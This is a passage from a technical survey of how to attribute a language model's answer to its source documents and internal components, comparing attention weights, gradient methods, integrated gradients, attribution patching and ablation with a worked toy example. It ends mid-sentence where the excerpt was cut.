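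- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the LSTM's weights to a simple network that sees each word without context. On film reviews it scored 0.905, against 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews its attention differed from the original by 0.41, where the maximum is 0.69, but its predictions differed by only 0.014.

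The adversaries' weights were usually poor guides for the simple network. On film reviews, they reduced its score to 0.700, well below its score with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures meaningful information about which words matter. But a word can help another network even if the LSTM didn't rely on it, so this is stronger evidence that attention shows which words are useful for the task than that it shows which words the LSTM used in a particular decision. The fourth test confirmed that models with quite different attention can make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide a single true explanation.

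The negative results were mainly about recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace limited their warning to these networks, and found much stronger correlations in their simple model. None of the three papers tested a transformer with many layers and heads, so their correlations do not carry over to current language models. Their explanation for the negative results still applies, because from the second layer on, a transformer's vectors also contain information from other positions.

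### Support and suppression

Attention weights cannot be negative, so they cannot distinguish a document that supports the answer from one that counts against it. Suppose we edit document A in the toy model to give "Munich". The answer is still "Berlin", with a margin of 1, but removing A would raise the margin to 7. A is the main evidence against "Berlin", but a heatmap would show any attention to it in the same colour as attention to B.

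Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test takes the item with the largest score, removes it, and computes

change = confidence with the item − confidence without it

If the score was positive but the change is negative, the explanation has presented evidence against the prediction as evidence for it. Liu and colleagues call this a violation. They tested nine explanation methods on six tasks and averaged the results over three ways of removing an item. Most methods had problems. Raw attention did worst, and norm-weighted attention also did badly, because neither can give a negative score. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which can be negative, greatly reduced the violations.

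The text models in this study were LSTMs and convolutional networks, and the transformers answered questions about images. The rate of violations would probably be different in a current language model answering from documents. Its attention weights would still lack a sign, because the softmax formula never produces negative values.

### Learning how to combine the heads

The usual way to get a single score for each document is to average its attention weights over all heads. This gives a head that copies answers the same influence as a head that attends mostly to the first token. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show that when Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about field goals in a football report, one head attended to the distances of the goals, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

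Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

score(source) = sum of coefficient(head) × attention(head, source) over all heads

A source can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. A head's attention to a source is the total weight on the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablated random subsets of the sources, half of them on average, and fitted the coefficients so that the scores predicted how the log-odds of the original answer changed. They used 32 ablations for each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 runs of the model.

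The toy model shows why this can work. When documents are removed at random, removing A lowers the margin by 6 if B is absent and by 0 if B is present, an average of 3. The same is true of B, and removing C has no effect. Suppose the first head has the weights given earlier, and a second head gives 0.45 to A, 0.45 to B and 0.10 to C. Averaging the two heads still puts C first, with 0.40 against 0.30 for A and B. But coefficients of −1 for the first head and 7 for the second reproduce the ablation results exactly:

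score(A) = −1 × 0.15 + 7 × 0.45 = 3

score(C) = −1 × 0.70 + 7 × 0.10 = 0

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on how a small reasoning model used its own chain of thought. They checked whether removing the five highest-scoring sources made the answer much less likely, and whether the scores predicted the effects of new random ablations. AT2 did better than gradients and average attention. It roughly matched a method that runs many ablations for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

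Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run of the model, while the ablation method needs at least 32 runs per answer for similar accuracy. The time saved makes up for the training after about 2,000 answers. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved answers on HotpotQA more than selecting passages with 32 ablations per question did.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to score regions of an image by their effect on a model's reasoning. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the rank correlation between predicted and actual ablation effects was 0.40 for average attention and 0.72 with learned coefficients. Random scores reached 0.31, probably because removing more regions tends to do more damage whichever regions they are. Average attention was only slightly better than that. The learned scores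 did about as well as the best slower method (0.71) in about a hundredth of the time.

### An estimate of what ablation would show

Attention can predict the effects of ablation partly because AT2 ablates a source by stopping every head from attending to it. If no head was attending to the source, blocking it changes nothing. If some heads were, the effect depends on the vectors they retrieve from it and on how later layers respond, and attention weights contain neither. The coefficients account for these factors only on average. For example, a head that usually copies answers gets a large coefficient because blocking its attention usually has a large effect. The coefficients transfer between datasets, which suggests that many heads have fairly stable roles.

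The average can be wrong for a single answer. Suppose again that document A gives Munich and that both heads attend to it exactly as before. AT2 still gives A a score of 3, although removing A would now raise the margin by 6. A negative coefficient would not fix this, because each coefficient belongs to a head and applies to every document that head attends to. In a real model, the heads might attend differently to a document that contradicts the others, and AT2's scores could then reflect the difference, but this is not guaranteed.

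Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two further limits. AT2 adds up the separate effects of sources, so it misses interactions between them. Attention also reflects all the words a model might write next, not just the one it writes, so a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both.

AT2 is best treated as an estimate of what ablation would show. Because it is calibrated on ablations, it also learns their errors. If blocking a document puts the model in a state it never normally enters, AT2's coefficients will reflect the model's behaviour in that state. Agreement between AT2 and ablation is therefore not independent evidence that a model relied on a document.

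## Gradient attributions

Unlike attention weights, gradient attributions reflect what later layers do with the information an attention head retrieves, and they can be negative for a document that counts against the answer. Their weakness is that a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while questions about evidence usually concern large changes, such as removing a document.

### The effect of a very small change

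The gradient of the margin y with respect to a number inside the model is how much y changes per unit of change in that number, when the change is tiny. Developers train neural networks with gradients, so standard software computes them efficiently. A single backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, gives the gradient for every number in the model.

Each number in a token's vector has its own gradient. Input-times-gradient combines them into a single score:

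score(token) = sum of x × ∂y/∂x over every number x in the token's vector

Adding up the scores of a document's tokens gives a score for the document. In a linear model, that score would equal what the document contributes to the output.

In the toy model, a and b replace these vectors. Suppose document A gives Munich and document B gives Berlin (a = −1, b = 1). Then s is 0, below its cap of 1, and the gradient is 6 for both documents. Input-times-gradient gives −6 to A and +6 to B. Both scores are correct because removing A would raise the margin by 6 and removing B would lower it by 6.

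The method fails on the original prompt, where both documents give Berlin. There a + b is 2, well above the cap, so slightly weakening either document leaves s at 1, and both gradients are 0. Memory gets a score of 2, so it looks like the only source of the answer, although the two documents together add 6 to the margin. Researchers call this saturation, because the output rises as a + b increases from 0 but is flat at the actual input.

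*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats this as a basic defect. It requires that if two inputs differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Changing only document A from Berlin to Munich lowers the margin from 7 to 1, so a score of 0 for A breaks the rule.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which measures the slope along a whole path instead of at one point. The user chooses a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the evidence. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

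IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at x′ + t(x − x′)

In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The scores have a property called completeness, meaning that they add up to the difference between the two outputs:

sum of IG(i) over all inputs i = y(x) − y(x′)

In the toy model, the baseline has no documents (a = b = 0) but still has memory available. At a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the full prompt, a and b both equal t, so a + b is 2t. The gradient for A is 6 until t reaches one half, where s reaches its cap, and 0 after that. The average is 3, so A and B each get a score of 3. The scores add up to 6, the difference between the margin with both documents (7) and with neither (1).

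A score of 3 is an equal share of the two documents' combined effect. It does not match the effect of removing A alone, which is 0, or of adding A to a prompt with no documents, which is 6. The score is more useful than the plain gradient's 0, but the equal split comes from the path. If we introduced all of document A before any of B, A would get 6 and B would get 0, and the scores would still be complete.

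Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles. Averaging over several paths can also do this. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input. Shapley values, which average over every order of introducing the inputs, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise points out that the method still relies on assumptions despite such proofs, because they fix the kind of method and the path in advance.

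Sundararajan and colleagues also consider it a strength that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if they compute that output differently. This is a limitation when the goal is to record what a model relied on, because integrated gradients on the input can show what the output responds to, but not which internal steps produced it.

### The baseline sets the question

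If both documents give Munich in the baseline (a = b = −1), the baseline margin is −11. Along the path to the original prompt, a + b rises from −2 to 2 and reaches the cap three quarters of the way. The average gradient for A is therefore 4.5, and a moves a distance of 2, from −1 to 1, so A's attribution is 4.5 × 2 = 9. B also gets 9. The two attributions sum to 18, which is the difference between the original margin of 7 and the baseline margin of −11.

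Both sets of scores are correct. The scores of 3 divide up the effect of having the two documents rather than none, and the scores of 9 divide up the effect of the documents giving Berlin rather than Munich. Memory gets 0 in both cases because both baselines include it. Against a baseline without memory, it would get 2. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to tell which effect integrated gradients divide up.

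Text has no obvious baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, and for text they suggest replacing each token's vector with zeros. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, also lists padding tokens, mask tokens, the average token vector and unrelated text, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Replacing a document's token vectors with zeros also differs from removing the document, because the positions remain and the model may respond to them as it would to strange words.

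Even with a sensible baseline, most points on the path don't correspond to any text. A vocabulary is a finite list of vectors, and the point halfway between the vectors for "Berlin" and "Munich" is usually not on it, so no text could produce that point and the model never received it in training. The model's gradient there may have little to do with how it handles real documents. The toy model has the same problem. No document half-states that Berlin is the capital, yet A's score of 3 comes entirely from the part of the path where a is below 0.5. Bau Lab describes a variant that follows a curved path closer to real word vectors and does better on sentiment and question-answering tasks. This reduces the problem, but most points on the curve still don't correspond to any word.

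### The sanity checks of 2018

Many gradient methods produce heatmaps, which people once judged by whether they looked reasonable. According to Bau Lab, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks in 2018 that do not depend on appearance. The first replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. The second trains the model on randomly assigned labels. In both cases the heatmap should change, because the model no longer computes what it did before.

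Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their heatmaps looked similar for trained and random models. Guided GradCAM mostly traced the edges of objects. Plain gradients and integrated gradients passed, which shows only that their scores depend on what the model learned. The scores can still be wrong, as when plain gradients give document A a score of 0.

### A limit on complete and linear methods

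Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot guarantee correct answers to questions about how a model would respond to a change. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, have both properties.

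The theorem also requires that, for any behaviour the user wants to test near the actual input, the class of possible models includes some that behave that way there and follow simple, piecewise linear patterns elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The baseline must also include inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as it usually does.

Under these assumptions, a model can behave in any way near the input and still give a feature any score. A variant of the toy model shows how:

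y = 3a + 3b + 2m − 1

Like the original, this variant has a margin of 7 with both documents and 1 with neither. Integrated gradients from the empty baseline gives A a score of 3 in both models. But lowering a from 1 to 0.9 lowers the variant's margin by 0.3 and has no effect in the original model, so the score alone does not distinguish the two models.

Bilodeau and colleagues summarise the result as no better than random guessing, which has a precise meaning here. Suppose a user looks at the scores and must decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Sensitivity is the chance that the user reports a fall when the output does fall, and specificity is the chance that the user does not report one when it rises. Both refer to the worst case among all the models in the class. The theorem states that

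specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves this limit, with 0.5 for each. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but it does not show that the scores are wrong half the time for the models people train in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested that separately with small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether attribution methods could identify if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was comparable to guessing on images. The experiments show that the problem arises in practice, but these networks are much simpler than language models, so the results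 don't show how often it affects a model answering from documents.

Despite the theorem, most attribution methods are correct for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user who knows more about the model than the theorem assumes may also be able to draw sound conclusions from attributions. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the end task precisely and querying the model directly. In their example, detecting whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features takes about 20,000 queries, if its output cannot change too steeply. Questions about documents can take far fewer. Testing whether the answer would change if document A gave Munich takes one more run of the model, while integrated gradients takes at least 20.

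### Attribution patching

Researchers also use gradients as a cheap estimate of interventions inside the model. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component whose effect it measures. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all of these effects from one backward pass. If h is a component's activation in the current run and h′ is the value that patching would put in its place, then

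measured effect = y(h′) − y(h)

estimated effect = (h′ − h) · ∂y/∂h

The estimate follows the slope at h as if the output changed in a straight line all the way to h′.

The toy model shows where this goes wrong if we treat a and b as activations that carry the documents' claims. In the original prompt, replacing a = 1 with a = −1 lowers the margin by 6, but the gradient is 0, so the estimate is also 0. If document A gives Munich and document B gives Berlin, replacing a = −1 with a = 1 raises the margin by 6. The gradient at a = −1 is 6 and a changes by 2, so the estimate is 12, twice the true effect.

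In trained models, gradient estimates can both miss effects and overstate them. *AtP* (2024) attributes missed effects to saturated attention. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, softmax is nearly flat, so a change to a query or key appears to have no effect. The paper's method recomputes the softmax exactly and estimates only the rest. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimated and measured effects of connections between components were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects.

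The accuracy of attribution patching also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the method's predictions with measured effects in models that control robots. In one model, the correlation was 0.95. In another, attribution patching predicted that changes to directions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but their measured effect was negative.

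Attribution patching makes a straight-line estimate, which goes wrong where the output curves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of this curvature arises in the layers after the patched component. The curvature from those layers was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself and almost uncorrelated with it, so correcting only the nearest softmax is not enough. Their correction uses an extra backward pass to measure the curvature of everything downstream, and it can repeat this at several steps along the path.

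Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives some of the errors for the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. In the name task, the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names, and in the fact task, it completes a factual statement. The last column is for GIM, a method that changes how gradients pass through softmax.

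| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 3.5 | too slow | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 48.7 | too slow | 71.4 |

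Here integrated gradients follows one head's activation from one run to the other. Because only that activation changes, completeness makes the exact integral equal to the measured effect, so the error should approach zero as the steps become finer. It nearly does on the name task, but ten steps still leave errors of 32 to 41% on the fact task, perhaps because the output changes too abruptly along the path. The two tasks are not directly comparable, because Zhang and Wang swapped names in one and inserted a random word in the other. But the fact task, where gradients were least accurate, is closer to the question of where an answer came from.

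An error of this size can hide an important component. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest measured effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved the head up to 12th. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), taking gradients halfway between the two activations, instead of at the start, also brought the estimates closer to the effects of patching.

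Another approach is to measure a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error. Many errors within a single prompt also had the same sign, so the median error in a small sample could be used to correct components outside the sample. With 256 exact measurements per layer, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, the total remaining error was about 1% of the total effect. That error was 11 to 26% lower than when the same computing time was spent checking only the largest estimates.

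Corrections learned from earlier prompts were less dependable. They cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task. A user therefore needs some exact measurements on their own task to know whether such a correction helps.

### Redundant evidence in softmax

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of patching one component at a time would miss redundant evidence. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how attention creates this problem. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between documents A and B and reads the same information from both. If we lower the attention score for A, softmax shifts weight to B, and the head's output barely changes.

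The gradient shows the same cancellation. Let w(j) be the attention weight on position j, and let g(j) be how strongly the output responds to that weight. Then

∂y/∂score(j) = w(j) × sum of w(k) × (g(j) − g(k)) over all other positions k

If the weights are 0.49 on A, 0.49 on B and 0.02 on C, and g is 6 for A and B and 0 for C, the gradient for A's attention score is 0.49 × 0.02 × 6, or about 0.06. B adds nothing to the sum because g is the same for A and B.

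Edin and colleagues developed GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) to estimate what would happen if several attention scores changed together. It makes three changes, all to the backward pass, so the model's answer stays the same. First, it flattens the attention weights when computing the gradient through softmax. With flattened weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, A's gradient is 0.48, eight times as large as without flattening.

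The second change treats the rescaling in layer normalisation as fixed, because it would otherwise partly offset any change to a component. The third prevents double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if x = 3, a query of 4x and a key of 5x multiply to 180. Setting x to 0 removes 180, but input-times-gradient gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360. GIM halves the gradient at such points.

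Like Halpern's definition of causation, Edin and colleagues' approach gives credit to redundant components, but not to a backup that starts contributing only after another component is removed.

In most tests, GIM's scores predicted the effect of deleting words better than older gradient methods. On yes-or-no reading questions with Llama-3.2-1B, a measure of how far the model's confidence falls when the top-ranked words are removed was 0.69 for GIM, 0.20 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for input-times-gradient. Edin and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the improvement to redundancy alone, because flattening the weights also changes the gradients in other ways. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, flattening sometimes made the scores worse.

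Zhang and Wang, by contrast, found GIM significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The findings disagree partly because the comparisons measure different things. Zhang and Wang used the effect of patching one head at a time as their reference, and this effect is small when another head can do the same job. GIM deliberately gives such heads credit, so it overestimates that effect. It is therefore a poor substitute for patching single heads, but it may still be a useful guide to what several heads do together.

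### Learning the scores

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores directly instead of deriving them from a fixed formula. Their method needs pairs of prompts with different answers. It starts with a score of 0 for every component and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random number k, the number of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher values for higher scores.
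3. Run the model with each component set to a mixture of its own activation and its value from the other prompt. The mask value is the share of its own activation.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model would favour the original answer more strongly.

Because k varies, the method learns a ranking in which smaller sets of top components are contained in larger ones. The top ten, for example, are all in the top hundred. The method rewards small sets that preserve the answer when most of the other components come from a different run, so in effect it searches for sufficient sets at every size.

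The method still uses gradients, but computes them at many mixtures of the two runs. Arora and colleagues prove that the first update gives a form of input-times-gradient, and that averaging over the possible first steps gives a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training can correct the errors of both methods. Adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores do not have to add up to a particular total, and the impossibility theorem therefore does not apply. The user also specifies the task to optimise, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

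Arora and colleagues' method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked components and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer remains, where 1 is the full model's preference. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components favour the answer far more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a measure that rewards small sets of components for keeping the right answer. On that measure, their method either beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component.

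The rankings also resembled those from patching each component exactly. Rankings from weaker gradient methods differed from them mainly for MLPs, and much less for attention heads. MLPs do most of the factual recall, so errors in scoring them could lead to wrong conclusions about the role of memory. The learned scores describe a whole set of prompt pairs, so they can identify the components that a model generally needs for a task. But determining whether document A or document B supported a particular answer requires a measurement on that prompt.

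## Removing documents and internal components

Ablation gives a measurement on a single prompt. Removing a document changes the text the model reads, while removing a component, such as an attention head, changes the model itself. We can delete a document, but later layers always read some value from a component, so we must choose a replacement value when we ablate one.

### Leaving out one source at a time

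Leave-one-out removes each source in turn and measures how much less probable the original response becomes:

score(source) = ln P(response | all sources) − ln P(response | all sources except this one)

A source can be a document, a paragraph or a sentence. Software computes how probable the original answer would have been without the removed sources, rather than having the model write a new answer.

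If we use the toy model's margin instead of the log probability, leave-one-out gives documents A, B and C a score of 0 each, although A and B together add 6 to the margin. It therefore fails to distinguish A and B, which both state the answer, from C, which is a recipe for rye bread.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes two further problems with deleting text. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence stays in place when we score the second, so the model can work out the age from its own words, and the document that gives the birth year may get a low score. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. If a sentence about Charlie comes between one about John and one about what "he" does at weekends, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

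### Random subsets and a linear fit

ContextCite removes many sources at once, in five steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and keep each one with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on what remains and record P, the probability of the original response.
3. Convert P to log-odds, ln [P / (1 − P)], which have no upper or lower limit and therefore suit a linear model better.
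4. Repeat with new random subsets, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its score.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most small weights to exactly 0, so 32 runs can be enough for a context of 98 sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In the summaries and answers that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined, few sentences mattered to any one statement.

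The toy model has only four relevant subsets, because document C has no effect. The best linear fit to them is 2.5 + 3a + 3b, where a and b are 1 if the document is present and 0 if it is not. (LASSO would make the weights slightly smaller.)

| Documents kept | Actual margin | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 2.5 |
| A only | 7 | 5.5 |
| B only | 7 | 5.5 |
| A and B | 7 | 8.5 |

A's weight of 3 is the average margin with A (7) minus the average without it (4). This improves on leave-one-out, because A and B now rank above C. But every prediction is wrong by 1.5, because a linear model can't fit a case where either document alone has the same effect as both together.

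The problem grows with the number of copies. If n documents all gave Berlin, the weight of each would be 6 / 2ⁿ⁻¹, because a document matters only when the random draw removes all the others. With five documents, each gets a weight of 0.375, so the weights sum to less than 2, although the documents together add 6 units. A fact that many sources repeat can therefore look unimportant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail in such cases and suggest setting aside a few runs to check the fit's predictions.

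The ContextCite paper tested the method on news summaries and two question-answering datasets with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity at finding sources whose removal made the response less probable. This test gave ContextCite an advantage because it measured the effects of ablations, which ContextCite learns from. In a more independent test, with malicious instructions planted in the documents, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

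In one of the exceptions, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model refused to discuss that subject even without the attack, so the attribution was probably right.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for every source, plus one for the full prompt. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce this cost in four ways:

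- **Reusing earlier computation.** Removing a sentence does not affect the keys and values of the text before it. Storing them saves about half of the computation in theory and made scoring about 1.6 times as fast in practice.
- **Starting with larger units.** The method removes whole paragraphs first, and then scores individual sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effects.
- **Using a smaller model.** The method can score a large model's response with a smaller model from the same family. For a response by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model 0.88.
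- **Discarding sources with the smaller model.** The large model then scores only what is left.

Combining these steps was more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out. At that speed, scoring the sources takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response.

AttriBoT aims to reproduce leave-one-out scores, so it also reproduces that method's errors. If documents A and B are separate paragraphs, removing either one has no effect, and AttriBoT may discard both before it scores any sentence. The smaller model could introduce another error. If it does not know the capital of Germany, it has to take the answer from a document, and that document would get a high score even if the large model had recalled the answer. The high correlations suggest that this was uncommon in HotpotQA, the dataset Liu and colleagues used, but they do not rule it out for a particular answer.

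### Evidence items that interact

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) compared three changes to a retrieved passage. They gave Qwen-3 8B five passages for each of 200 HotpotQA questions and chose one to change, preferably a relevant one that the model reported using. They removed it, replaced it with a passage that did not support the answer, or added a second copy.

The model answered 58.5% of the questions correctly with the original passages, 28.5% after the removal and 27.0% after the replacement. In a separate test without any passages, it answered 22% correctly, so removing one well-chosen passage produced most of the drop in accuracy that removing all five did. Adding a copy left accuracy at 58.5% but slightly changed which passages the model reported using.

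They also removed two supporting passages, separately and together, in 51 questions. The F1 score of the answers fell by 0.205 without the first passage, by 0.186 without the second and by 0.493 without both. The drop was much larger without both mainly because the answers to most questions depended almost entirely on one passage, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, rather than because the passages interacted strongly. Within a single question, removing both passages lowered the score by only 0.046 more, on average, than removing whichever passage mattered more.

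A real interaction appeared in seven of the 51 questions, where removing either passage alone did no harm but removing both did. One of these questions asked for a book series that the model could identify from either an article about *Animorphs* or one about *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. When both articles were removed, it named a different series.

Jain and Vedam call such passages complementary, but documents A and B show the same pattern because they are redundant. Two documents are complementary in the usual sense if the answer needs both. We can compare the two cases by changing the toy model so that the margin is 7 with both documents and 1 otherwise:

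| | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without both | Weights in a linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| The answer needs both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 and 3 |

The linear weights are identical, so they cannot distinguish redundant documents from complementary ones. Leave-one-out can, but it gives two redundant documents scores of 0 and 0, the same as two irrelevant ones. Removing both documents together distinguishes these cases, because the output changes only if the documents are redundant.

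Ordinary documents often state the same fact more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines questions about long reports, papers and slides, using annotators' marks of where each answer was. In 19.5% of the questions from one benchmark, a required fact also appeared elsewhere, often in a sentence that restated a chart. Repetition was most frequent in financial reports, where it affected 14 of 26 questions.

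Yuan and colleagues then hid parts of the documents from four models. They tested each model on 25 to 32 questions that it had answered correctly and for which the input stated the relevant fact more than once. When they hid only the marked location, 76 to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20 to 53% when they hid every known copy. For 41 to 56% of the answers, hiding one location suggested that the model did not need the fact, but hiding all the copies showed that it did. Hiding the copies found by an automatic search had 78% of the effect of hiding all the annotated ones. A practical remedy is to group sources by the fact they state and remove the whole group.

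### What replaces an ablated component

To ablate the activation s in the toy model, we replace its value with another. Suppose that memory is always available and that both documents give Berlin in half of all prompts (s = 1) and Munich in the other half (s = −2). The table shows four ways to ablate s when the documents give Berlin and the margin is 7.

| Method | Replacement for s | New margin | Fall |
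|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Mean ablation | The average over all prompts, −0.5 | −2 | 9 |
| Resample ablation | The value from a random prompt, 1 or −2 | 7 or −11 | 0 or 18 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage over all prompts, about −0.17 | About 0 | About 7 |

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a carefully matched prompt instead of a random one. In the toy model, a value of 0 happens to mean that the documents favour neither city, but 0 usually has no such meaning in a real model.

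Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage a replacement can do. It deletes the information the component carried, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Mean ablation does both here, because a value of −0.5 favours Munich. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or create a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

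Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing. It replaces a component's output with the single value that, used on every prompt, changes the model's predictions least. With this value, the toy model gives Berlin and Munich about equal probability. Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 with the name task described earlier. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage measured with the older methods therefore came from the inserted value, not the lost information.

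The result still depends on the choice of prompts. If both documents gave Berlin in every prompt, the best constant would be s = 1, and ablating s would have no effect. Mean ablation would fail in the same way, so both methods need prompts with different answers.

Zero ablation can be especially disruptive because all components share the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant components into unfamiliar states. In its experiments, a reduced model needed more components to keep its performance when zeros replaced the rest.

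### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate what a component does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, and the total effect, which is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation might also disrupt later layers, but it was often much smaller.

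Two changes in later layers explained the difference. Another attention layer contributed more than usual, and late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. These backups appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

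McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that would hide a component from ablation. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the margin:

- **Erasure.** A later MLP subtracts whatever the head adds. The margin gains nothing from the head, with or without ablation.
- **Backup.** A later component adds nothing while the head works, and adds 3 when the head is missing.

Ablating the head leaves the margin unchanged in both cases. This null result is accurate for erasure, where the head made no net difference to the answer, but misleading for a backup, where the head supplied the 3 units in the original run. The backup case is another example of the preemption problem, and McGrath and colleagues suggest using Halpern's theory of actual causes to decide which component was responsible.

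Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They measured

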